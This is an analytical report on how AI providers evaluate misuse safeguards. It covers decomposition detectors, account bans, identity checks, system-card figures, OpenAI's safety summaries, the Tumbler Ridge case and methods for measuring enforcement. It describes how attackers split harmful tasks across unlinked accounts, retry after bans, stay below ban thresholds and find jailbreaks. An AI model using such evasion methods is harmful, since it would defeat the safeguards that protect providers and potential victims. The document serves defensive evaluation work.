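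Rotating the attacker's role also builds in the test's main assumption, that attack requests are indistinguishable from harmless ones. The replay can measure what happens when this is true, but not how often it is true of real traffic. Brown and colleagues' results with a trained prompt classifier suggest that attack requests sometimes differ from harmless ones.

TwinGate performed much better in its original test. Its detector learns to place requests that serve the same malicious goal close together, and it blocks a new request that falls near an earlier one. Without any account information, it blocked at least one request for more than 76% of malicious goals, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% per request. In a stricter subset of the test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had typically received one or two answers before it.

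The harmless traffic probably explains much of the difference. TwinGate used the same models to split harmless and malicious tasks, which helped keep the detector from relying on writing style. But the harmless tasks came from general instruction datasets and the malicious ones from safety benchmarks, so the detector could still tell them apart by subject. The August replay removed most of that advantage by having harmless users ask for the same operations.

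The replay copy was also faulty because it read less than 5% of each request. After repairing it, Sun and colleagues still found no threshold that stopped attacks within both caps. Some thresholds looked acceptable under the 1% cap alone but blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic, so a test with only one kind of harmless request could have made the detector look usable.

One could also reasonably object that the 1% cap is too strict. Matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic in the replay with retries. At that share, an exact ledger that blocked a quarter of them would affect about 155 in every million harmless requests. A provider might accept that, since Anthropic's classifiers flagged about 500 items per million in shadow deployment. Sun and colleagues reply that this way of counting understates a safeguard's burden. The average does hide that security professionals and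 students could lose a quarter of their requests for these operations. The calculation also assumes perfect recognition and a complete list of harmful tasks, and covers only one attempt per operation.

### What user labels assume

Benchmarks that label users or scenarios group related requests for the detector. The newer benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also does this, because each attack sits within one of its roughly 6,200 transcripts. These tests measure whether a detector can recognize an attack once its requests are grouped. When an attacker uses accounts that the service can't link, the hardest part is finding which requests belong together, and these benchmarks don't test that.

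Replay tests with true user labels are still useful because a detector that fails with correct labels will probably fail without them, and because some services have reliable user identities. But the measured detection rate applies to deployment only if the service can produce the same labels.

Benchmark designers could measure this by running each campaign once with the true account labels and again with the campaign divided among unlinked accounts. The drop in detection would show how much the detector depends on account linkage. A third run could put unrelated harmless users in one group to measure how often the detector mistakes their combined requests for an attack. The requests could stay the same, so these runs would add little to the cost of building the dataset.

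Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluations report which unit a safeguard accumulates evidence over, such as an account or the whole service, and why requests in that unit should belong together. They also recommend reporting results for retries and new identities, and including harmless users who ask for the same things as the attacker. Without those users, a safeguard could get a low attack success rate by refusing every request on a subject.

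### Identity checks and outside evidence

Services can get around these limits by obtaining information that isn't in the request log, or by making new accounts harder to get. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organization, using a government-issued document. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists further requirements for individuals seeking cybersecurity access, including a paid plan and a hardware security key. If each new identity needs another document and another key, an attacker can't retry indefinitely. A new account is also stronger evidence of misuse when few harmless users have reason to open one.

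These checks cover only part of each service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases", and OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already have. In the tasks that Sun and colleagues studied, the service should allow each request, so the attacker may never need the restricted access. To estimate the effect of identity checks, a test would have to require verification for the same requests as the real service does. It would also need the price of replacing a banned account, which researchers can measure separately.

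Outside evidence can sometimes link accounts that their owners meant to keep apart. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI labs that were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Some accounts also shared payment methods.

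This evidence is weaker for small campaigns. The labs' accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, roughly 670 per account, while a task in the replay needs about four answers. A campaign of four answers leaves far fewer patterns to find. Anthropic's figures also cover only the campaigns it identified, so they don't provide a detection rate.

The same investigation found the opposite grouping problem. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Even if all the accounts were correctly linked to the network, it would be wrong to treat all their requests as one campaign. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI began reviewing outside services that give users direct access to its models on November 20, 2026. These services must investigate suspected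 violations, and they may be able to separate customers whom OpenAI sees as one account.

Verifying identities also doesn't reveal who shares answers. Three people with genuine documents can each ask for one part of a task and combine the results, and the service's log will again look the same as if they were strangers. Identity checks would force an attacker to recruit people instead of opening accounts, which is probably much harder, but a per-person record still wouldn't reveal the campaign.

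## Testing account bans separately and combining the results

A ban protects a service only while the banned user stays out. Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, propose measuring how long banned users take to get back in and adding that time to the results of an ordinary attack test. They designed the method for a hypothetical developer and did not carry it out, so it provides no evidence yet of how well bans work.

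### Two tests and one curve

Threat experts first choose a set of harmful requests that represents a route to serious harm. In the main test, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) try to get these requests answered while every safeguard except the ban is running. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them so, adds time to their score and lets them continue. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and back into the service.

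According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing all safeguards at once is often impractical. The time penalty keeps some realism because red-teamers still have a reason to avoid setting off alarms.

Each red-teamer gets a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled against the time they spent. Red-teamers may reword a request, split it up, and combine parts of answers from any number of conversations. A grader scores the material from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The test therefore counts decomposition attacks. If the separate requests raise no flags, the developer adds no time for bans, and the curve correctly shows that bans made no difference.

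In the invented example below, a red-teamer fulfils 20 requests in 10 hours and triggers four would-be bans. The second team needed 6 hours to regain access after each ban, so the total is 10 + 4 × 6 = 34 hours.

| Requests fulfilled | Hours of effort | Would-be bans so far | Adjusted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 15 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 34 |

An attempt curve would count the attempts but leave out the time that bans add. Bans account for 24 of the 34 hours here, so the result depends heavily on the second team's estimate.

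### From hours to people who persist

Clymer and colleagues use the curve in an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI system adds. The model covers lone novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Let *Q* be the number of requests such a person would make per hour without safeguards, and let *E*(*r*) be the time they need to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours, then

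$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The person reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. Some people will have given up by then. The expected harm is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from each success, and *f*_T(*t*) describes how the time people are willing to invest varies. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded AI and for a world without the AI. The difference is the uplift.

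To continue the invented example, suppose 100 people start a harmful project that takes 400 hours without AI. An AI with no safeguards would answer 20 requests and cut the time to 200 hours. Suppose also that the share of people still trying after *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/200), so they give up after 200 hours on average.

| Situation | Hours needed | People who finish, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 400 | 14 |
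| AI without safeguards | 200 | 37 |
| AI with every safeguard except bans | 210 | 35 |
| Bans added, 6 hours to regain access | 234 | 31 |
| Bans added, 24 hours to regain access | 306 | 22 |

If returning after a ban takes 6 hours, bans raise the time spent evading safeguards from 10 hours to 34. But only four fewer people finish, because the extra 24 hours are a small part of a long project. The safeguards would cancel the AI's 200-hour saving if each return took 47.5 hours. In this example, the second team would mainly need to find out whether returning takes closer to six hours or two days.

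The result also depends on how persistent people are. If they gave up after 50 hours on average, the 24 hours added by the bans would reduce the number who finish by 38%, rather than 11%. Clymer and colleagues would estimate persistence by surveying threat experts. They call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommend choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

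The model doesn't penalize banning harmless users, so a developer could get a better result by banning every account at the first flag. To measure how often the ban rule would ban harmless users, the developer could run it in shadow deployment and report the false-positive rate per account.

### When the cost of a ban varies

Adding the same number of hours for each ban assumes that the fourth replacement account is as hard to get as the first. It may be harder. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes banning a user's other accounts and taking steps to detect and stop new ones. If the four replacements took 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours, the total in the example would be 55 hours. Replacements could also get easier once someone finds a reliable source of accounts. If the first took 6 hours and the others one hour each, the total would be 19 hours.

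An average can also hide large differences between attackers. Suppose half of them need one hour to return after a ban and half need 11. The average is still 6 hours, but an attacker in the first group needs 14 hours in total and one in the second needs 54. If every attacker were willing to spend up to 20 hours, a calculation from the average would predict that nobody finishes, when half would. Clymer and colleagues account for some of this variation by combining the red-teamers' curves into a distribution, but the second team's results need to be a distribution too.

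Some banned attackers may never get back in. If each ban permanently shut out a quarter of the remaining attackers, only about 32% would return after the fourth. A ban test that averaged return times only for attackers who got back in would miss this effect, just as time to detection is misleading when it leaves out missed campaigns.

A three-day wait for account approval takes little effort, and the attacker can work on other parts of the project in the meantime, but the wait would still matter to someone in a hurry. The second team could record working time and waiting time separately, then add only the waiting time that delays the project.

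How hard it is to return after a ban also depends on how a person reaches the model. Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, and OpenAI can block one of an app's users by identifier. OpenAI tells these companies to prevent blocked users from opening a new account. The time needed to return therefore depends partly on the app's sign-up process, and a different app would normally give the same person a different identifier. A ban test on OpenAI's own website would not measure the effect of either the sign-up process or switching apps. Users can also appeal a ban, so the second team should include appeals among the ways it tries to regain access.

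### Paid testers and real attackers

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be more capable than the novices they represent. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and replaces those who do much worse than the rest. None may own shares in the company, because they would gain from an easy launch. A public bounty programme brings in others, who earn money only for requests they fulfil. All red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, whereas someone with a real project would need particular answers in a particular order. These choices should make the main test underestimate how long a novice would need, which is safer than overestimating it.

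It is harder to tell how well testers represent people's reactions to a ban. A ban gives a red-teamer a worse score, but a real user might fear the police, especially because the hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to them. Some users would stop after the first warning, and an arrest would end the project. In the model, the AI system affects risk only through time, so the model leaves out both effects and probably underestimates the value of enforcement against cautious novices.

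Criminals may also have options that the second team can't legally use, such as stolen accounts or other people's identity documents. Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts adjust the result for these. If experts thought a criminal could get a working account in an hour, the total in the example would fall from 34 hours to 14. A developer should therefore publish the measured and adjusted times separately, because the adjusted time relies partly on expert judgment.

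Clymer and colleagues also say that a developer needs to run the ban test only once for a given set of identity checks. That seems too optimistic, because the checks may stay the same while stolen accounts become cheaper or a new way around the checks spreads online. The main test continues throughout deployment, and the developer should keep the time penalty just as current.

### Attacking without a real ban

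The method also assumes that red-teamers would attack in the same way if they really lost their accounts. But their behaviour depends on the size of the penalty. If a more careful approach takes three extra hours and avoids one ban, it is worthwhile when a ban delays them by six hours but not when it delays them by two. The developer therefore needs to run the ban test first and tell the red-teamers what the penalty is.

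For the same reason, a developer can't reliably estimate the effect of a new penalty by applying it to old results. The last row of the table does this with four bans that occurred when the penalty was 6 hours per ban. With a 24-hour penalty, red-teamers would probably have been more careful, so the true total would be at most the 306 hours shown and possibly much less.

A red-teamer who continues after a would-be ban keeps the old account's history. If the service applies stricter filters to flagged accounts, the red-teamer faces those filters, but a real attacker with a new account might not. If the service restricts new accounts, the real attacker faces restrictions that the red-teamer might not. The developer could avoid both problems by resetting the red-teamer's record at each would-be ban to match that of a new account.

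Some real bans follow a human review that takes hours or days, so the attacker may get more answers before losing access but won't know which request caused the ban. If the test shows a ban message immediately, the red-teamer gets better feedback than a real attacker would. To reproduce the delay, the developer would have to send the test logs through its normal review process.

Testing the two parts separately can miss strategies that combine them. An attacker might open ten accounts in advance and send two requests from each, staying below the ban threshold. If the main test gives each red-teamer one account, they can't use this strategy. One simple fix is to let red-teamers take an extra account at any time and add to their total the hours the second team needed to get one. At 6 hours per account, nine extra accounts would add 54 hours, so accepting four bans would be the better choice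 in the example. At one hour per account, nine extra accounts would add 9 hours and four bans would add 4, and avoiding bans might save enough effort to make up the difference.

Account bans can also interact with other safeguards. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a jailbreak that worked on every request could fulfil the whole set before the next update, but experts in the example judge that a real novice would benefit from no more than three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer run an extra update after every three fulfilled requests. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can give several variations of each one to different red-teamers to collect more data on how well the updates work. An update could also block an attacker's method while the attacker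 is regaining access after a ban. If the delay is only added to a score afterwards, the test misses this effect.

A smaller test with real bans could check the combined estimate. If the estimate is 34 hours and a few red-teamers who face bans need about that long, the separate tests are probably adequate. If they need 15 or 80 hours, the developer would know that the parts interact. The results would vary more than the main test's, but checking the total requires less precision than searching for jailbreaks.

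### The AI Security Institute's principles

Clymer and colleagues build on guidance from February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they should stop.
2. Describe the safeguards that the deployed system will use.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work.
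4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

In the second step, the Institute distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards, such as regular updates, keep the other two effective over time. Since bans usually depend on what the classifiers flag, a developer would have to test the connection between them as well as each part.

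The kinds of evidence the Institute suggests include red-teaming all the safeguards together or one at a time, static tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It also recommends having outside organisations collect or review the evidence. Under these principles, a per-sample benchmark is acceptable evidence about a classifier, but a developer whose stated requirement is that attackers cannot complete a harmful project would need more evidence.

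The Institute asks for reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard after launch. Repeating a per-sample benchmark every month could reveal such a decline in a classifier, but not in a ban system.

For the reassessment step, Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer keep testing after launch, with one month to act before estimated risk passes its limit. In their simulation, a jailbreak suddenly disables all the safeguards, but risk takes three months to pass the limit because people need time to complete their projects. The same reasoning would not work for harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests. Bans that depend on repeated suspicious requests would also have little time to take effect against such harms.

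### What system cards from 2026 report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes automated reviews of accounts that the company's classifiers flag often enough, sometimes followed by a human review. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For an earlier model, OpenAI had switched suspicious users to a less capable one, but it replaced that approach with both blocks on individual messages and action against users.

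The card's text contains no figures for how many accounts OpenAI reviewed or banned, how quickly it acted, or how many users returned. Its safety figures concern responses and conversations. For example, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before other safeguards act. That leaves 466 violations per million outputs, which could come from a few persistent accounts or several hundred people.

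OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) defines the threat more broadly. It assesses cyber risk by operation and campaign, including users who combine permitted steps across sessions and accounts. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction", because it expects an attacker to need repeated help. This reasoning is close to that of Clymer and colleagues, whose curve would express the friction in hours.

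The card's safeguards chapter also lists other possible responses to a flagged account, including extra monitoring, stricter blocking and an invitation to apply for trusted access, but it gives no figures for account enforcement. Its results mostly concern responses, requests or single tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones.

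Two of OpenAI's other tests come closer to measuring the use of history. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses to biology prompts with its stricter setting for high-risk situations turned on. OpenAI also tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard that supplies safety information from earlier conversations. Both tests measure how the model responds once the service has recognised a risk. Estimating the effect on a campaign would also require knowing what share of attackers the service recognises and how many answers they get before it does.

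OpenAI reports one measure of attack effort, an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its automated red-teaming, counting only the model under attack. The searches found additional jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. But the total doesn't show how much effort each jailbreak took or how many harmful requests it could fulfil, so it can't be converted into a time-cost curve. Four outside organisations also tested the safeguards through a special interface that showed when and where a block occurred. They found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The chapter doesn't report any bans these tests would have triggered or any time penalties.

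Anthropic's single-turn scores for its Fable models cover responses, and its launch figure covers sessions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% across its products. This is a substantial improvement for users, but it doesn't establish how many accounts were affected.

Companies have a good reason to withhold exact ban thresholds, which would tell attackers how many suspicious requests they could send. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards, partly because the details could help attackers, and that report may include account-level results. But a company could publish the median number of would-be bans per fulfilled request in its red-team tests, and a rough range for the time needed to regain access, without disclosing the threshold or the methods used to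 regain access.

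## Evidence from deployed services

Live services have real users, accounts and penalties, which most tests lack, so their records could show how well history-dependent safeguards work. So far, companies have mostly published internal test results, totals and descriptions of individual cases.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A user might talk on Monday about hurting a former partner and ask on Friday how to find someone's address. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 so that ChatGPT could connect messages like these.

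OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's safety summaries work. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual summary of the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the summary for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then withhold details, try to calm the situation or direct the user to help. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create them and how long to use them.

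OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In tests spanning several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, it improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm. The single-conversation improvements probably come from changes to the model's training, since a model that can read the whole conversation doesn't need a summary of it.

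OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If the 52% is a relative increase, it could describe any of these results:

| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Reduction in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.4% | 13% |
| 40% | 60.8% | 35% |
| 60% | 91.2% | 78% |

If OpenAI meant percentage points, a starting rate of 20% would have risen to 72%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) avoids this problem by giving both rates for an earlier update. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders scored the new version of GPT-5 at 91% and the previous version at 77%. The same change can be reported as a gain of 14 percentage points, a relative improvement of 18%, or a 61% reduction in failures.

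OpenAI also evaluated the summaries themselves more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean either that many summaries contain a small mistake or that about one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. The difference matters because a false note about a user could affect later conversations.

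In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without summaries, which suggests that the summaries do little harm to ordinary use. But mistaken summaries are most likely to affect people who discuss violence or suicide for harmless reasons, such as novelists and nurses, and OpenAI published no false-positive rate for them. OpenAI also did not publish the number of test conversations, how long it keeps the summaries, or any results from live use.

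The evaluation is reasonable evidence that the updated system responds more safely when risk builds up over several conversations. It doesn't separate the effect of the summaries from the effect of the new training, which would require testing the same model with and without the summaries. It also doesn't show how often a summary changes what a real user goes on to do.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at a school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

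OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

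Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. It then gave the account's details to the police.

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits dispute how OpenAI decided not to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) describes seven cases from April and 30 more from September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. In the September complaints, they also allege that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The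 Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that leadership overruled those who recommended a referral.

British Columbia's government has also sued. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The Canadian Press reported on December 5 that a California judge had ordered the shooter's ChatGPT conversations made public (*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The conversations should help outsiders judge how specific the threats were.

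The table separates the stages of the case.

| Stage | What OpenAI acknowledges | What is disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the first account | An automated system flagged it in June 2025 | How specific the threats were |
| Deciding what to do | OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it | Who decided, and why |
| Detecting the second account | OpenAI missed it until after the shooting | Whether its conversations alone should have triggered a flag |
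| Outcome | The police had no referral from OpenAI before the attack | Whether a referral would have prevented it |

A detection benchmark would count the first account as a success, because the system flagged it eight months before the attack. To prevent violence through a police referral, however, a service has to detect the user, decide to refer them, and give the police something they can act on in time. The probability of success is

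$$P(\text{prevented})=P(\text{flag})\times P(\text{referral}\mid\text{flag})\times P(\text{effective action}\mid\text{referral}).$$

Suppose these probabilities are 90%, 20% and 30%. The service then prevents 5.4% of attacks this way. Perfect detection would raise that to only 6%, while doubling the referral rate would raise it to 10.8%, if the police remained equally effective. A detection benchmark measures only the probability of detection.

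New referral criteria don't help with old cases unless someone reviews those cases again. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under its current criteria, which no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had revised its criteria several months before the letter, but it contacted the police about the account only after the shooting.

Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI for such a review of messages it had flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him reassessments were already under way. Comparing the old and new decisions would show how many more people OpenAI refers to the police under the new threshold. Measuring whether those referrals are useful would also require knowing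 what the police found.

The Tumbler Ridge case is strong evidence that a banned user can return and that detection does not guarantee a referral. We can infer little from it about how often either happens, because the case became public only after a mass killing. Suppose OpenAI bans 2,000 accounts for violent content in a year, and four of their owners would go on to attack someone. Referring everyone would include all four, but also 1,996 people who would not have attacked anyone. OpenAI would need data on both groups to choose a referral threshold.

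It is also hard to determine what a referral would have achieved. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the coroner will examine the role of AI together with access to weapons and mental health services. A referral's effect would have depended partly on these circumstances and on what the police already knew.

### Counting referrals and bans

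OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 and said the referrals were helping disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not publish figures for earlier quarters, the number of users or conversations involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

Two very different services could report the same total:

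| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users planning serious violence | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct referrals | 160 | 20 |
| Mistaken referrals | 40 | 180 |
| Dangerous users missed | 40 | 1,980 |

Suppose two services each make 200 referrals. Service A finds 80% of its dangerous users, and 80% of its referrals are correct. Service B finds 1% of its dangerous users, and 10% of its referrals are correct. The referral count alone can't distinguish them because it doesn't show how many dangerous users there were or how many referrals were wrong.

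Even Service A's figures don't measure how much violence it prevents. Without the referrals, some of the 160 people might have abandoned their plans, and relatives might have reported others. Estimating the referrals' effect requires a comparison group.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and is banned from approaching his son as a condition of his release. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The case shows that a referral can lead to serious action by the authorities, but an arrest does not establish that an attack would have happened.

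Comparing totals over time would not solve the problem. If OpenAI made 300 referrals in the next quarter, the increase could come from a larger number of violent users, better detection, a lower threshold for referral or growth in ChatGPT's user base. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 are equally hard to interpret, because a higher figure could mean either that enforcement improved or that banned users opened more accounts.

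Other totals measure different activities, so adding them together would not give a meaningful measure of enforcement. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. Governments initiate emergency requests, whereas the company initiates referrals to the authorities.

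OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027 with data from the second half of 2026. It has promised to discuss how effective its safeguards are, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing bans, referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. If OpenAI reported how many accounts it reviewed and referred, and how often a second reviewer agreed, readers could at least separate changes in the number of suspicious accounts from changes in the decisions about them.

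### Threat reports

In a November 2025 threat report, Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in September and spent about ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them.

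This is good evidence that attackers use decomposition outside laboratory tests and that a company can connect the pieces. But Anthropic did not stop every intrusion in time. The case also provides no estimate of how often such campaigns succeed, because Anthropic's reports do not include the campaigns it missed.

Anthropic's 2026 report on model copying has the same limitation. The campaigns it describes were also unusually large and therefore easier to find, so they may misrepresent the typical attacker. Outside researchers also have little information to check. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had to design the attack in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* around the little that companies have disclosed about real ones.

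Companies could estimate the number of missed campaigns by comparing two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. If one method finds *n*₁ campaigns, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose a company's automated monitors find 40 campaigns, reports from other companies lead it to 30, and 12 are found both ways. The estimated total is 100. The company has found 58 different campaigns, so it has probably missed about 42.

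The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make a campaign more likely to be on the other. Careless attackers are probably easier to find by either method, which would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. The estimate would also leave out campaigns that neither method could find.

A company could also hire testers to run realistic but harmless campaigns on the live service without telling the investigators. If the investigators found 15 of 20, the detection rate for that kind of campaign would be 75%. With only 20 campaigns, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 89%. The result would still depend on how closely the testers imitated real attackers.

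### Introducing a rule in stages

To measure the effect of a safeguard, a company needs to compare similar users who did and did not face it. One way is to introduce a new rule to some groups before others. If *E* is the rate of some harmful behaviour in the early group and *L* is the rate in the late group, the estimated effect is

$$(E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}})-(L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}}).$$

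Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a rise in questions about violence after a news event.

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after ending several such chats. The effect of the pauses could be estimated if OpenAI introduced them in some countries two months before others. Suppose the number of users making violent requests then fell from 40 to 25 per 100,000 in the early countries and from 38 to 34 in the others. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two declines, a reduction of 11 per 100,000. A before-and-after comparison in the early countries alone would give 15.

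The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pauses. OpenAI could check whether the groups' earlier trends were similar and strengthen the comparison by choosing the early countries at random. It would also have to use the same detector everywhere, since a new detector could change the number of recorded requests even if behaviour stayed the same.

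Choosing which outcome to measure is harder. A paused account can't send requests, so its recorded misuse falls to zero even if the user immediately opens another account. A useful measure would track a person's misuse across accounts, or count harmful requests in the month after the pause ends.

Before-and-after comparisons are still better than no live data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in recent production traffic. Unlike the tests of safety summaries, this estimate comes from real use, but it measures what the model wrote, not what happened to users. OpenAI also warns that later estimates may differ as its definitions, methods and users change.

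### Comparing cases near a threshold

When a service acts on accounts whose risk score passes a fixed cutoff, researchers can use a regression discontinuity design, which compares accounts just above the cutoff with accounts just below it. If the cutoff is 0.80, accounts that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably similar, so a sudden difference in what their users do later is likely to come from the safeguard.

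Human review makes the comparison less clean, because reviewers don't ban every account above the cutoff and may ban some below it. Researchers can adjust for this by calculating

$$\text{effect of a ban}=\frac{\text{change in the outcome at the cutoff}}{\text{change in the share of accounts banned at the cutoff}}.$$

Suppose reviewers ban 10% of accounts just below the cutoff and 60% just above it. Within a month, 30% of users just below the cutoff and 20% of those just above it make another harmful request from any account. The share banned is therefore 50 percentage points higher just above the cutoff, and the share who make another harmful request is 10 points lower. Dividing −0.10 by 0.50 gives an estimated effect of a ban of −20 percentage points for users whose ban depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

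The result might not apply to the most dangerous users, whose scores are far above the cutoff. It would be wrong if attackers could adjust their behaviour to stay just below the cutoff, or if the service also introduced another measure, such as closer monitoring, at the same score.

This design could work for bans, which are common, but probably not for the effect of police referrals on violence. Suppose 1% of people just below the referral threshold would commit serious violence, and a referral cuts that to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group. At 200 referrals per quarter, OpenAI would take almost six years to refer that many people, even if every case were close to the threshold.

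Researchers could instead measure more common outcomes, such as whether the police considered a report credible or found a weapon. These outcomes would show whether referrals contain useful information, but not how many attacks the referrals prevent.

### Auditing bans and reversals

Appeals provide some information about wrongful bans. OpenAI lets users appeal and reviews each appeal to confirm the outcome. However, the success rate of appeals does not give the rate of wrongful bans, because many banned users never appeal.

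Suppose a service bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 users appeal, and reviewers overturn 200 of those bans. The overturned bans are 20% of appealed bans and 2% of all bans. To find wrongful bans that nobody appealed, the service could audit a random sample of 500 of the other 9,000. If 25 of the 500 were wrong, the service would estimate about 450 wrongful bans among the 9,000. Adding the 200 overturned bans gives an estimate of 650, or 6.5% of all bans, assuming the appeal decisions were correct.

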